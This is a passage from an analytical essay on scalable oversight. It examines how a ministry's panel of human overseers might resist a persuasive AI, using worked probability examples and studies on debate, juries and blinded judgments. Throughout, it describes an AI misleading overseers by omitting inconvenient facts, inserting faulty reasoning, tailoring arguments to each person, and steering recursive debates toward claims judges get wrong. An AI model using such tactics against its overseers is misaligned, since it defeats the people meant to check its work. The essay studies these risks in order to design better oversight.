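Sasahara and colleagues also suggest using the frequency of splits to detect shared errors. Ten independent advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time should split, with at least two on each side, on 62 per cent of questions. If the ministry's ten advisers split on only 20 per cent, they may be making the same mistakes. A mixture of very easy and very hard questions, or advisers of unequal ability, could also explain the low figure, so the ministry would have to allow for such factors first. It would also need past questions with known answers to estimate how accurate the advisers are.

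## Does a more varied panel help?

Besides using a rival AI to change what the overseers hear, the ministry could choose eleven overseers who are unlikely to all be fooled by the same argument.

The panel needs members with different weaknesses. Overseers who differ in age, class and politics can still all miss the flaw in the AI's argument about simplifying. Even two public health doctors with the same training may have different weaknesses if one of them remembers a campaign that backfired. Background is useful only as a clue to such differences, and may be a poor one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the AI was more persuasive than skilled debaters in nearly every demographic, political and psychological subgroup.

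The ministry may learn more from how people reason. Liu and colleagues had people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit, and 242 of them explained their verdicts. Those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. This is only an association, but if concentrating on physical evidence is a better way of judging, the ministry could ask every overseer to start there, which would make them both more alike and more accurate.

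### Same weaknesses or different ones?

In the example with a ceiling of 0.9, the AI's case is misleading on one question in ten, and every overseer's accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.3 on those questions. Suppose instead that six of the eleven overseers tend to go wrong when the AI leaves out an inconvenient fact, and the other five when its argument contains a faulty step. Each problem arises on a tenth of questions, and the two never arise together. Every overseer's overall accuracy is still 0.75.

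The panel does better, though. When the AI leaves out a fact, five overseers keep their usual accuracy and the majority is right with probability 0.583. When the argument has a faulty step, six keep it and the majority is right with probability 0.719. Overall, the panel is right with probability

0.8 × 0.988 + 0.1 × 0.583 + 0.1 × 0.719 = 0.921,

compared with 0.897 when everyone had the same weakness. The ceiling also disappears. In a very large panel with the same mix, the average overseer is right slightly more than half the time on both kinds of difficult question, so the majority's accuracy approaches 1. Nobody on the panel has become a better judge.

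The AI could undo this by leaving out a fact and including a faulty step on the same question. If it did both on every difficult question, a fifth of the total, each overseer would be right 70 per cent of the time and the panel 81 per cent. The panel would then do worse than the one with a single shared weakness.

### What Page's identity does and doesn't promise

Scott Page, an American social scientist, is known for an equation that people often cite in favour of varied groups. He calls it the diversity prediction theorem. It applies to estimates of a quantity, such as the number of lives saved:

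squared error of the average = average squared error − spread.

The spread is the average squared difference between the individual estimates and their average. The equation follows from writing each overseer's error as the panel's error plus the difference between that overseer's estimate and the panel's average. Squaring this sum gives the panel's squared error, the squared difference, and a cross term. The differences add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel when we average over the panel.

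Suppose the exaggeration would really save 1,000 lives, and four overseers estimate the number. The top row of the table shows their estimates. In the other two rows, the ministry has replaced the overseer who said 900.

| Estimates | Panel's average | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500, 1,300, 1,100, 900 | 1,200 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
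| 1,500, 1,300, 1,100, 500 | 1,100 | 150,000 | 140,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,500, 1,300, 1,100, 2,100 | 1,500 | 390,000 | 140,000 | 250,000 |

Both replacements increase the spread by the same amount. The overseer who says 500 reduces the panel's error from 200 lives to 100, because this overseer errs in the opposite direction from most of the others, but the one who says 2,100 raises the error to 500.

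The equation is true of any set of estimates, but it can't be used to predict what will happen when the set changes. A new member usually alters the average squared error as well as the spread, and the panel improves only if the spread grows by more than the average squared error does. The equation does guarantee that the squared error of the panel's average is never larger than its members' average squared error. There is no such guarantee for a majority vote, and on a misleading case the ministry's original panel is right 8 per cent of the time, although each member is right 30 per cent.

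Page and the economist Lu Hong also made the bolder claim that a random group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The best individuals may all use the same methods, in which case adding another contributes little. Grim, Singer and colleagues note in *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions* that Hong and Page's result seems to have depended on the particular kind of problem in their model, and that researchers still dispute how general it is.

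Grim and colleagues built a computer model of a jury. It contains 100 reasons for or against guilt, some stronger than others, and the correct verdict is the one that all 100 together support. Each of twelve jurors starts with fifteen reasons, and the jurors share reasons one at a time until they all agree. When one group of jurors had better access to the reasons for guilt and another to the reasons against, evenly mixed juries did best. When the groups knew different reasons but neither leaned toward guilt or innocence, mixing them helped only a little, by reducing how often jurors repeated what others already knew. When only one group could see strong evidence of innocence at first, three jurors from that group were enough to make the jury about as accurate as the best juries in the other simulations.

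In the model, three jurors can have a large influence because everyone hears their reasons. On the ministry's panel, three overseers who know about a failed campaign have only three of the eleven votes and cannot tell the others about it.

### How many resistant overseers does a panel need?

The original example has one kind of misleading case. Suppose some overseers resist it, meaning they are right with probability 0.8 whether the case is sound or misleading. The rest are right with probability 0.3 when the case is misleading.

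| Resistant overseers out of eleven | Majority right if the case is misleading | Majority right overall | Ceiling for a large panel with the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.897 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.206 | 0.910 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.439 | 0.933 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.583 | 0.948 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.719 | 0.961 | 1 |

Five resistant overseers cut the panel's error rate from about 10 per cent to 5 per cent. They are a minority, but only one or two of the other six need to reach the right answer on their own for the panel to get it right.

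The ceiling jumps between four and five resistant members because the panel's average accuracy on misleading cases rises above one half. With a resistant share s, that average is 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s), which passes one half when s is 40 per cent. Four out of eleven is 36 per cent, and five is 45 per cent. Just above the threshold, accuracy approaches the ceiling slowly as the panel grows. A panel of 101 with 46 resistant members would be right 97 per cent of the time.

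For a panel of eleven, then, each resistant overseer is useful, and there is nothing magical about the fifth.

### Juries of people who read the same debate

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury on AI debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three rounds. In a comparison condition, the participant questioned a single copy, which argued for one of the statements.

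The 507 participants chose a statement before and after the arguments. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Some participants then discussed the question, either with other people or with two AI models.

| | Right before | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single advocate, 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
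| Debate, 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate and majority vote, 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate and confidence-weighted vote, the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate and discussion among people, 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate and discussion with two AIs, 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Debate alone and both kinds of vote produced statistically significant improvements. Discussion produced no measurable gain beyond that from reading the debate, although it made people more confident.

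The groups of three resemble the ministry's panel because their members had read the same debate and never met. Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards from people in the other debate conditions. Across those conditions, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after reading a debate. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But with only 72 groups, the result is also compatible with errors that overlapped completely, which would mean voting added nothing. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the debate.

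The groups' starting beliefs mattered much more than the voting rule. After the debate, majority votes were right 83 per cent of the time in groups where most members had begun with the correct general belief, and 42 per cent where most had begun with the mistaken one. Debate had improved both kinds of group, but groups of three in which most members began with the misconception were still wrong more often than right. This is some evidence against drawing most of a panel from people who share a prior belief, at least if the ministry doesn't know which belief is correct.

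Weighting votes by confidence worked slightly better than counting them equally. People who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. Accuracy was 61 per cent across all the judgments Carro and colleagues analysed for this, and 75 per cent among those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. The ministry should be careful about copying this with a single advocate, where average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Weighting by confidence could then give the most influence to the people the AI had fooled.

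### Juries of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also assembled panels of AI judges. They told each judge to start from either the correct or the mistaken general belief, and made the correct side the majority in half the panels. The judges in uniform panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Varied panels drew on five models from three companies, and each judge in them also had a persona with a religion, a political affiliation and other characteristics.

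Discussion raised the accuracy of judges on varied panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. On uniform panels of seven, accuracy went from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. The difference seems to come from which judges changed their answers. On the uniform panels, correct judges in the minority abandoned their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while incorrect judges in the minority switched to the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. On the varied panels, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Forcing uniform panels of three to reach a consensus made them significantly less accurate.

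Going from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain under any procedure, with or without variety.

These results support varied panels only indirectly. The varied panels differed in both model and persona, so it is unclear which difference helped. Their advantage appeared during discussion, which the ministry's panel does not have. Carro and colleagues did not test separate voting with varied panels or deliberately vary the make-up of the human groups. The debaters also defended statements the researchers had assigned to them, rather than looking for the questions on which a particular panel was weakest.

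Other work on AI judges suggests that useful variety is hard to find among the best ones. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible jury of three from its five most accurate judges. The best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 89.55 per cent, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Judges that make different mistakes might do better together, but to choose them, an organisation would have to know which answers each one gets wrong, which it doesn't know when it is using them. According to *RoPoLL* (2026), correlations between AI judges typically lie between 0.3 and 0.7. If those are the correlations between their errors, a jury of any size is worth at most 3.3 independent judges at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.4 at 0.7.

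Known weaknesses are easier to plan for. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) studied AI models that compare the safety of two answers and found that irrelevant features, such as an apology, influenced their judgments. The most robust jury tested was one whose members' weaknesses balanced one another, though apologies and the order of the answers still affected it. The ministry could likewise look for overseers who tend to miss different things, if it had a record of what each had missed.

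### An AI that searches for weak points

A jury has a harder task when the AI can choose which claim to dispute. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata discuss this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In a recursive debate, two AIs break a large question into smaller claims, and the judge rules only on the claim they end up disputing. A dishonest debater can therefore try to steer the debate towards a claim that the judge gets wrong, and if it can find one, even a judge who is right about almost everything offers little protection.

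As Carro and colleagues describe the proposal, a jury could reduce this risk if its members don't share systematic errors. Suppose the debater can steer towards any of 100 claims, and each juror is wrong about ten of them. The debater can then exploit ten claims against a single judge, or against a jury of any size whose members are all wrong about the same ten. If each juror's ten errors are random and independent of the others', the majority of a three-person jury will be wrong on about three claims on average, so the debater will still usually find at least one to exploit. With eleven jurors, the chance that the majority is wrong on at least one of the 100 claims is about 3 per cent.

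That protection depends on how many claims the AI can search through. If it has 1,000 to choose from and each juror is still wrong about a tenth of them, the chance that at least one would fool a majority of the eleven rises to about 26 per cent. Most experiments measure average accuracy, which is a poor guide to this danger.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata present juries as a possible remedy that needs testing. They leave open whether jurors' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy, how varied a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to one another, and whether people and AIs should serve on the same jury. They warn that a jury can't correct a bias most jurors share, which is consistent with what Carro and colleagues saw in their uniform panels.

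*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks how to get a reliable training signal from people who know less than the AI they are judging and who have limited attention, cognitive biases and "moral blind spots". Its questions include whether to weight judgments by confidence, pool them across several people, let people talk before they decide or give them more time. It also asks whether people can learn anything about an AI's reliability from questioning it or from surface features such as its tone. None of its questions is about which people to put on a panel together, so the choice that matters most for shared weaknesses has had little attention.

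### Arguments that work on everyone

A more basic objection to varied panels is that a capable AI may find arguments that work on all kinds of people. It also needs only six of the eleven votes. If the ministry balances its panel among doctors, lawyers and parents, the AI could get a majority with a case that persuades most people in two of those groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving people many facts persuades them more than personalisation does, which gives this objection some support. An AI could also give each overseer the argument most likely to work on that person, so that differences between overseers protect the panel less.

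Some participants in Liu and colleagues' debates partly resisted the manipulative rhetoric. Only 30 per cent correctly identified the side using it, and they still chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Thirty per cent of a panel of eleven is about three people, fewer than the five who lifted the ceiling in the example.

How much a more varied panel helps depends on whether the weaknesses overseers share matter more than those that differ between them. Gaps in specialist knowledge probably differ from one overseer to another, but the difficulty of noticing what someone has left out is probably shared, and no choice of panel members will remove it.

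### Resistance and stubbornness

The ministry might try to recruit people who are hard to persuade, but someone who rejects every proposal resists every misleading case and is still of no use as a judge. In this table, six overseers are ordinary and five have passed some test of resistance.

| The five selected overseers | Right on sound cases | Right on misleading cases | Panel right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
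| Like the other six | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.897 |
| Resistant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.948 |
| Somewhat stubborn | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.901 |
| Very stubborn | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.595 |

Mild stubbornness cancels nearly all of the benefit, because sound cases are nine times as common as misleading ones. If approving a bad proposal did much more harm than rejecting a good one, the ministry might still want the mildly stubborn overseers.

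On moral questions, stubbornness is hard to tell apart from a difference in values. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision. An overseer who thinks officials must never mislead the public will vote against the exaggeration however good the AI's argument is. She may be right, and may belong on the panel for reasons of fairness, but her vote doesn't show whether the argument was sound. Adding people with different values changes which verdict the panel tends to reach, and this can look like resistance to persuasion if the ministry counts only how often they vote no.

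A better test would use sound cases as well as misleading ones. Suppose each candidate judges ten past proposals of each kind, and the ministry accepts candidates who judge at least six of each kind correctly. A resistant candidate would pass about 94 per cent of the time, an ordinary one about 5 per cent, and a very stubborn one less than 1 per cent. A somewhat stubborn candidate would pass 61 per cent of the time, so the ministry would need more cases to exclude such candidates.

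It would also need proposals whose merits had since become clear, and there are few of these for moral questions. The test would measure resistance only to the kinds of misleading case it contained. Even if all eleven overseers had passed it, they might still share a weakness that a newer AI could find.

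## Does it help to keep the AI's arguments from some overseers?

With a rival AI or a more varied panel, every overseer still hears an AI's arguments. The ministry could also collect judgments from *unexposed overseers*, people who haven't heard the AI's arguments. They can still be wrong, but not because those arguments misled them.

### Three ways to get unexposed judgments

The ministry could ask every overseer to vote before meeting the AI. Each reads a short neutral brief about the campaign and the disease, then writes down a vote, which the ministry keeps private. Each then spends an hour with the AI and votes again. Every overseer hears the AI's reasons, and the ministry knows what each of them thought beforehand. But by the final vote, they have all heard the same case.

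The ministry could also keep the AI away from a random half of the panel. Half of the overseers, chosen by lot, meet the AI while the others spend the same hour thinking about the brief, and then everyone votes. The AI's case can't have caused any errors in the unexposed half, and the ministry can compare the two halves fairly. The drawback is that half of the panel never learns what the AI could have taught it.

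The quickest option is to consult an unexposed overseer only when the others disagree, but this fails when a misleading case persuades everyone. If two overseers hear a case that misleads 95 per cent of people, both will approve the proposal 90 per cent of the time, and the ministry won't consult anyone else. It is safer to consult an unexposed overseer when the AI's answer differs from that of someone who hasn't heard it.

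### Recording a judgment first

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI's conclusions alongside each X-ray, and others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who recorded a diagnosis first were no slower, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when it differed from the AI's conclusions. So recording a judgment first protected them from bad advice partly by making them less open to good advice.

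People don't always hold so firmly to a judgment they have recorded. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts moved, on average, about halfway from their own first assessment towards the AI's, and that the AI influenced them more under time pressure. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found that doctors who saw an AI's diagnosis first scored 85 per cent and doctors who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, which was not a significant difference. But their trial, with 70 doctors, was designed to detect a difference of about 10 points.

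The same trial suggests that the AI shouldn't see the recorded judgments. Everett and colleagues' system, a customised GPT-4, was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them and 3 per cent when it had not. An AI seeking approval could use the records to prepare a reply to each overseer's doubts.

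Comparing votes before and after can also miss some of the AI's influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first judgment already matched the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. Some overseers may favour the exaggeration from the start and might have changed their minds if the AI hadn't reassured them, but their votes would be the same before and after.

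The ministry could count the first judgments as well as compare them. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. They hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people, whose individual forecasts were then slightly less accurate. But for 62 of 103 earnings announcements, the average of these blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings than the average of matched ordinary forecasts.

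In a pilot covering 13 companies, the blind users could then see the other forecasts and revise their own. The average of the original forecasts was significantly more accurate for ten companies, and the average of the revised forecasts was significantly more accurate for two, though some of the differences were tiny. Estimize averages numbers, and its users influenced one another without any AI, so the result may not carry over to the ministry's vote. It is still a reason to keep the first judgments after collecting the second ones.

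### A person, an AI and a tie-breaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a method in which none of the people see the AI's output. A person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues simulated the method on ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI help and worked out what the method would have decided. They then compared the method's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

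The method beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a tie-breaker in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. It also beat advice with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three. All three were from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, on which unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time.

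For a first judge of middling ability, the method was 9.7 points more accurate than AI advice when the tie-breaker was among the best performers, but 3.3 points less accurate when the tie-breaker was among the worst.

For a panel that is supposed to catch an AI's mistakes, the overall figure is less important than what happened when the AI was wrong:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The method's accuracy compared with advised people | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
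| The method's accuracy compared with people who had no AI | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |
| After a disagreement, tie-breaker chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |
| After a disagreement, advised person chose the right answer | 34% | 80% |

The method did better because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. On these figures, AI advice would be the better choice if accepting a wrong AI answer were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

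### Why tie-breakers missed the AI's errors

The method gives the AI a vote. When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right. Even if each person were right in 70 per cent of those cases, with independent errors, both would be right in only 49 per cent, so one person working alone would do better.

People and the AI also tend to find the same cases difficult. The tie-breakers never saw the AI's answers, yet they were right much less often when the AI was wrong. A blurred image or a well-made deepfake can fool both. Keeping the AI's arguments from an overseer removes one shared cause of error but leaves another, the difficulty of the case.

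*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, explores this with simulations. If people's decisions are highly correlated with the AI's and with one another's, the method can't beat both the AI alone and a majority of three people. It does best when the AI is about as accurate as a person and makes different mistakes.

The 80 per cent figure for advised people may reflect stubbornness more than insight, because they still kept their own answer 66 per cent of the time when they disagreed with the AI and it was right. They were also doing classification tasks, usually with a label, a probability or a short explanation from the AI, and none of them faced an hour of argument.

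Sustained persuasion could reduce the 80 per cent, but it couldn't affect the tie-breakers' 47 per cent, because they never hear the AI. If a wrong AI converted overseers as often as the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment converted people who opposed its position, only 52 per cent of overseers who began with the right answer would keep it. Rahman and colleagues' results for a single wrong advocate imply that at most about 61 per cent of people who began right stayed right. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differed, but they suggest that the advised people's advantage would shrink a lot against an AI that argued its case.

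The ministry couldn't use the method unchanged, because its AI always argues for approval. If that counted as the AI's vote, a proposal would pass whenever either person approved it. If two unexposed overseers each independently rejected 70 per cent of bad proposals, 51 per cent of bad proposals would pass, compared with 30 per cent if one of them decided alone. Requiring both to approve would reduce the share of bad proposals that pass to 9 per cent, but if each also independently approved only 70 per cent of good proposals, only 49 per cent of those would pass.

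### Splitting twelve overseers at random

Suppose the ministry adds a twelfth overseer, chooses six at random to meet the AI, and requires seven yes votes for approval. As in the example with a ceiling of 0.9, the AI's case is sound for nine in ten proposals, and the overseers who hear it approve 80 per cent of good proposals and 70 per cent of bad ones. The other six overseers are right 70 per cent of the time on good and bad proposals alike, and the overseers' errors are otherwise independent.

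| Who hears the AI | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Panel right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 98% | 88% | 0.894 |
| Six of the twelve | 95% | 38% | 0.915 |
| Nobody | 88% | 4% | 0.890 |

The split panel is the most accurate overall, and it approves less than half as many bad proposals as the fully exposed panel. But both results depend on how well unexposed overseers judge proposals the AI is wrong about. If they were right about those only 47 per cent of the time, like Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers, the split panel would approve 71 per cent of bad proposals. Its overall accuracy would be about 0.88, slightly worse than the fully exposed panel's.

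The split also lets the ministry measure the AI's influence. Suppose five of the six exposed overseers approve the exaggeration, but only two of the six unexposed ones do. If the AI's argument had made no difference, the same seven overseers would have approved it in either group. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the twelve meet the AI, and 112 of them would put at least five of those seven in the exposed group. A gap this large would therefore arise by chance 12 per cent of the time.

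To get that probability below 5 per cent, the ministry would need a gap of at least four votes. Even if the AI's argument raised each overseer's chance of approving from 30 to 70 per cent, a very large effect, the gap would be that large only about a quarter of the time. To detect the effect 80 per cent of the time, the ministry would need a little over twenty overseers in each group.

Recording overseers' judgments before they hear the AI makes better use of a small panel. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* compared designs across six studies and found that measuring the same people repeatedly gives substantially more precise results with little or no bias. Suppose all twelve overseers vote, hear the AI and vote again, and the AI raises approval from 30 to 70 per cent only by converting overseers who had voted no. There is a 56 per cent chance that at least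 five overseers will switch to yes. If switches in either direction were equally likely, five switches would all be to yes only one time in 32.

Some overseers might have changed their minds after an hour's thought, even without meeting the AI. The ministry could allow for this by combining the two designs. Everyone would record a vote, half would then meet the AI while the others thought about the brief, and the ministry would compare how much each half's votes changed.

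The ministry could also repeat the split over many decisions. With approval rates of 30 and 70 per cent, the standard error of the gap is about 26 percentage points for a single decision and about 6 for the average over twenty. The ministry would then know fairly well how much the AI sways its overseers in general, but not whether the AI had misled them about this campaign.

### What a gap does and doesn't reveal

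A clear gap between the judgments of randomly chosen groups shows that the AI's argument moved people, but not whether it moved them towards the truth. The overseers who didn't hear the argument may have avoided being misled by a bad one, or they may have lacked a fact that would have changed their minds.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz alone or with a persuader, who argued for right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. Human persuaders with a financial incentive raised accuracy when they argued for right answers. When they argued for wrong ones, accuracy was 62.4 per cent, 7.8 points below that of people who took the quiz alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now well out of date, raised and lowered accuracy by more than the human persuaders did. Without the answer key, an observer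 could have seen that persuaded people answered differently, but not whether persuasion had made them more or less accurate.

Doctors choosing treatments for sepsis showed a similar pattern in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). One version of the AI listed plans to consider. When its advice was good, doctors chose a listed plan 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 29.7 per cent for unaided doctors. When its advice was poor, the figures were 17.8 and 1.8 per cent. The size of the shift towards listed plans did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

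A gap is still useful evidence if unexposed overseers are right more than half the time. In the example, the odds that a proposal is acceptable are 9 to 1 before anyone votes. Five yes votes from the six exposed overseers raise them to about 12 to 1. If only two of the six unexposed overseers vote yes, the odds fall to about 2 to 1. The proposal is probably still acceptable, but the official now has much more reason to check it. If unexposed overseers were right about bad proposals only 47 per cent of the time, the odds would instead fall to about 3.4 to 1.

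Even with a large panel, the lack of a gap between the two groups doesn't prove that the AI's case is sound. The AI's arguments may support a mistake that both groups would have made anyway. Or some of the supposedly unexposed overseers may have gone home and asked the same AI about the campaign.

### Should anyone decide a moral question without hearing the reasons?

Whether the exaggeration is permissible depends on the reasons for and against it, and the AI may know some of the best ones. Suppose it has found that honest campaigns failed in three similar outbreaks and many children died. An overseer who hasn't seen the AI's arguments would vote without knowing this. If she votes no and blocks the campaign, the panel has decided a moral question partly out of ignorance.

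The objection is especially strong if the right verdict is the one an overseer would endorse on reflection, because reflection includes hearing the best arguments on both sides. Overseers who haven't seen the AI's arguments are free of its influence, but their judgments may be further from that standard than those of overseers who have.

Courts withhold some information from jurors. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) describes American rules of evidence that "blindfold" jurors to facts that might influence them in legally unacceptable ways. Such rules can keep out hearsay or a defendant's past crimes. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended such practices under the name *epistemic paternalism*, which means controlling what evidence people see, without consulting them, so that they are more likely to reach the truth.

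This precedent only partly supports the ministry. Courts exclude particular kinds of evidence, but they don't ask half of the jury to reach a verdict without hearing the prosecution's case. The ministry could ask its overseers to agree to the split in advance, so that the AI's arguments wouldn't be kept from anyone without their consent, but the overseers who didn't hear them would still be voting without reasons that might matter.

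One reply is to delay the AI's arguments instead of withholding them. The unexposed overseers could record a vote, hear the AI's arguments and then vote again. Everyone would hear the arguments before making a final decision, and the ministry could still compare votes cast with and without them. But if only the final votes counted, misleading arguments could persuade the whole panel. The earlier votes would protect the ministry only if it acted on them.

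An official without a vote could instead question the AI, check its factual claims and write a two-page summary of its argument for the overseers who don't meet it. They would get the main reasons without the flattery, speed or volume of claims. This could make a real difference, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as they did.

Restating an argument doesn't remove its flaws, though, so the AI's faulty argument about simplifying could still mislead everyone who reads the summary. The official might also be misled by the AI, or leave out its best point. People who read the summary are therefore still partly exposed to the AI, and the official becomes another common cause of their errors.

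Comparing overseers who only read a summary of the AI's reasons with those who talked to it would still be informative. If most of those who talked to the AI approve the exaggeration and most of the readers don't, the AI's manner may have been more persuasive than its reasons. The conversations may also have cleared up honest doubts that the summary left open, so the ministry would need to ask the overseers who talked to the AI what convinced them.

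The ministry could also leave the decision to overseers who have heard the AI's arguments, and use the votes of unexposed overseers only to decide whether a proposal needs further review. Those votes could then delay a good proposal but not defeat it. The table shows how often such delays would happen with six overseers in each group, if unexposed overseers are right 70 per cent of the time.

| Extra yes votes in the exposed group that trigger a review | Bad proposals reviewed | Good proposals reviewed |
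|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 72% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 49% | 10% |
| 4 or more | 25% | 2% |

Since reviewing a good proposal does much less harm than rejecting it, the ministry can order a review when the gap is too small to be convincing statistical evidence. If a gap of two votes triggered a review, the ministry would review about 316 of every 1,000 proposals. Of those, 72 would be bad, and it would miss another 28 bad ones.

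The reviewers would have to find out why the groups disagreed. They could check the AI's facts, look for evidence it had left out and ask the unexposed overseers to respond to the argument that persuaded the others. If the reviewers relied on the same AI for this, they might make the same mistake as the overseers it had misled.
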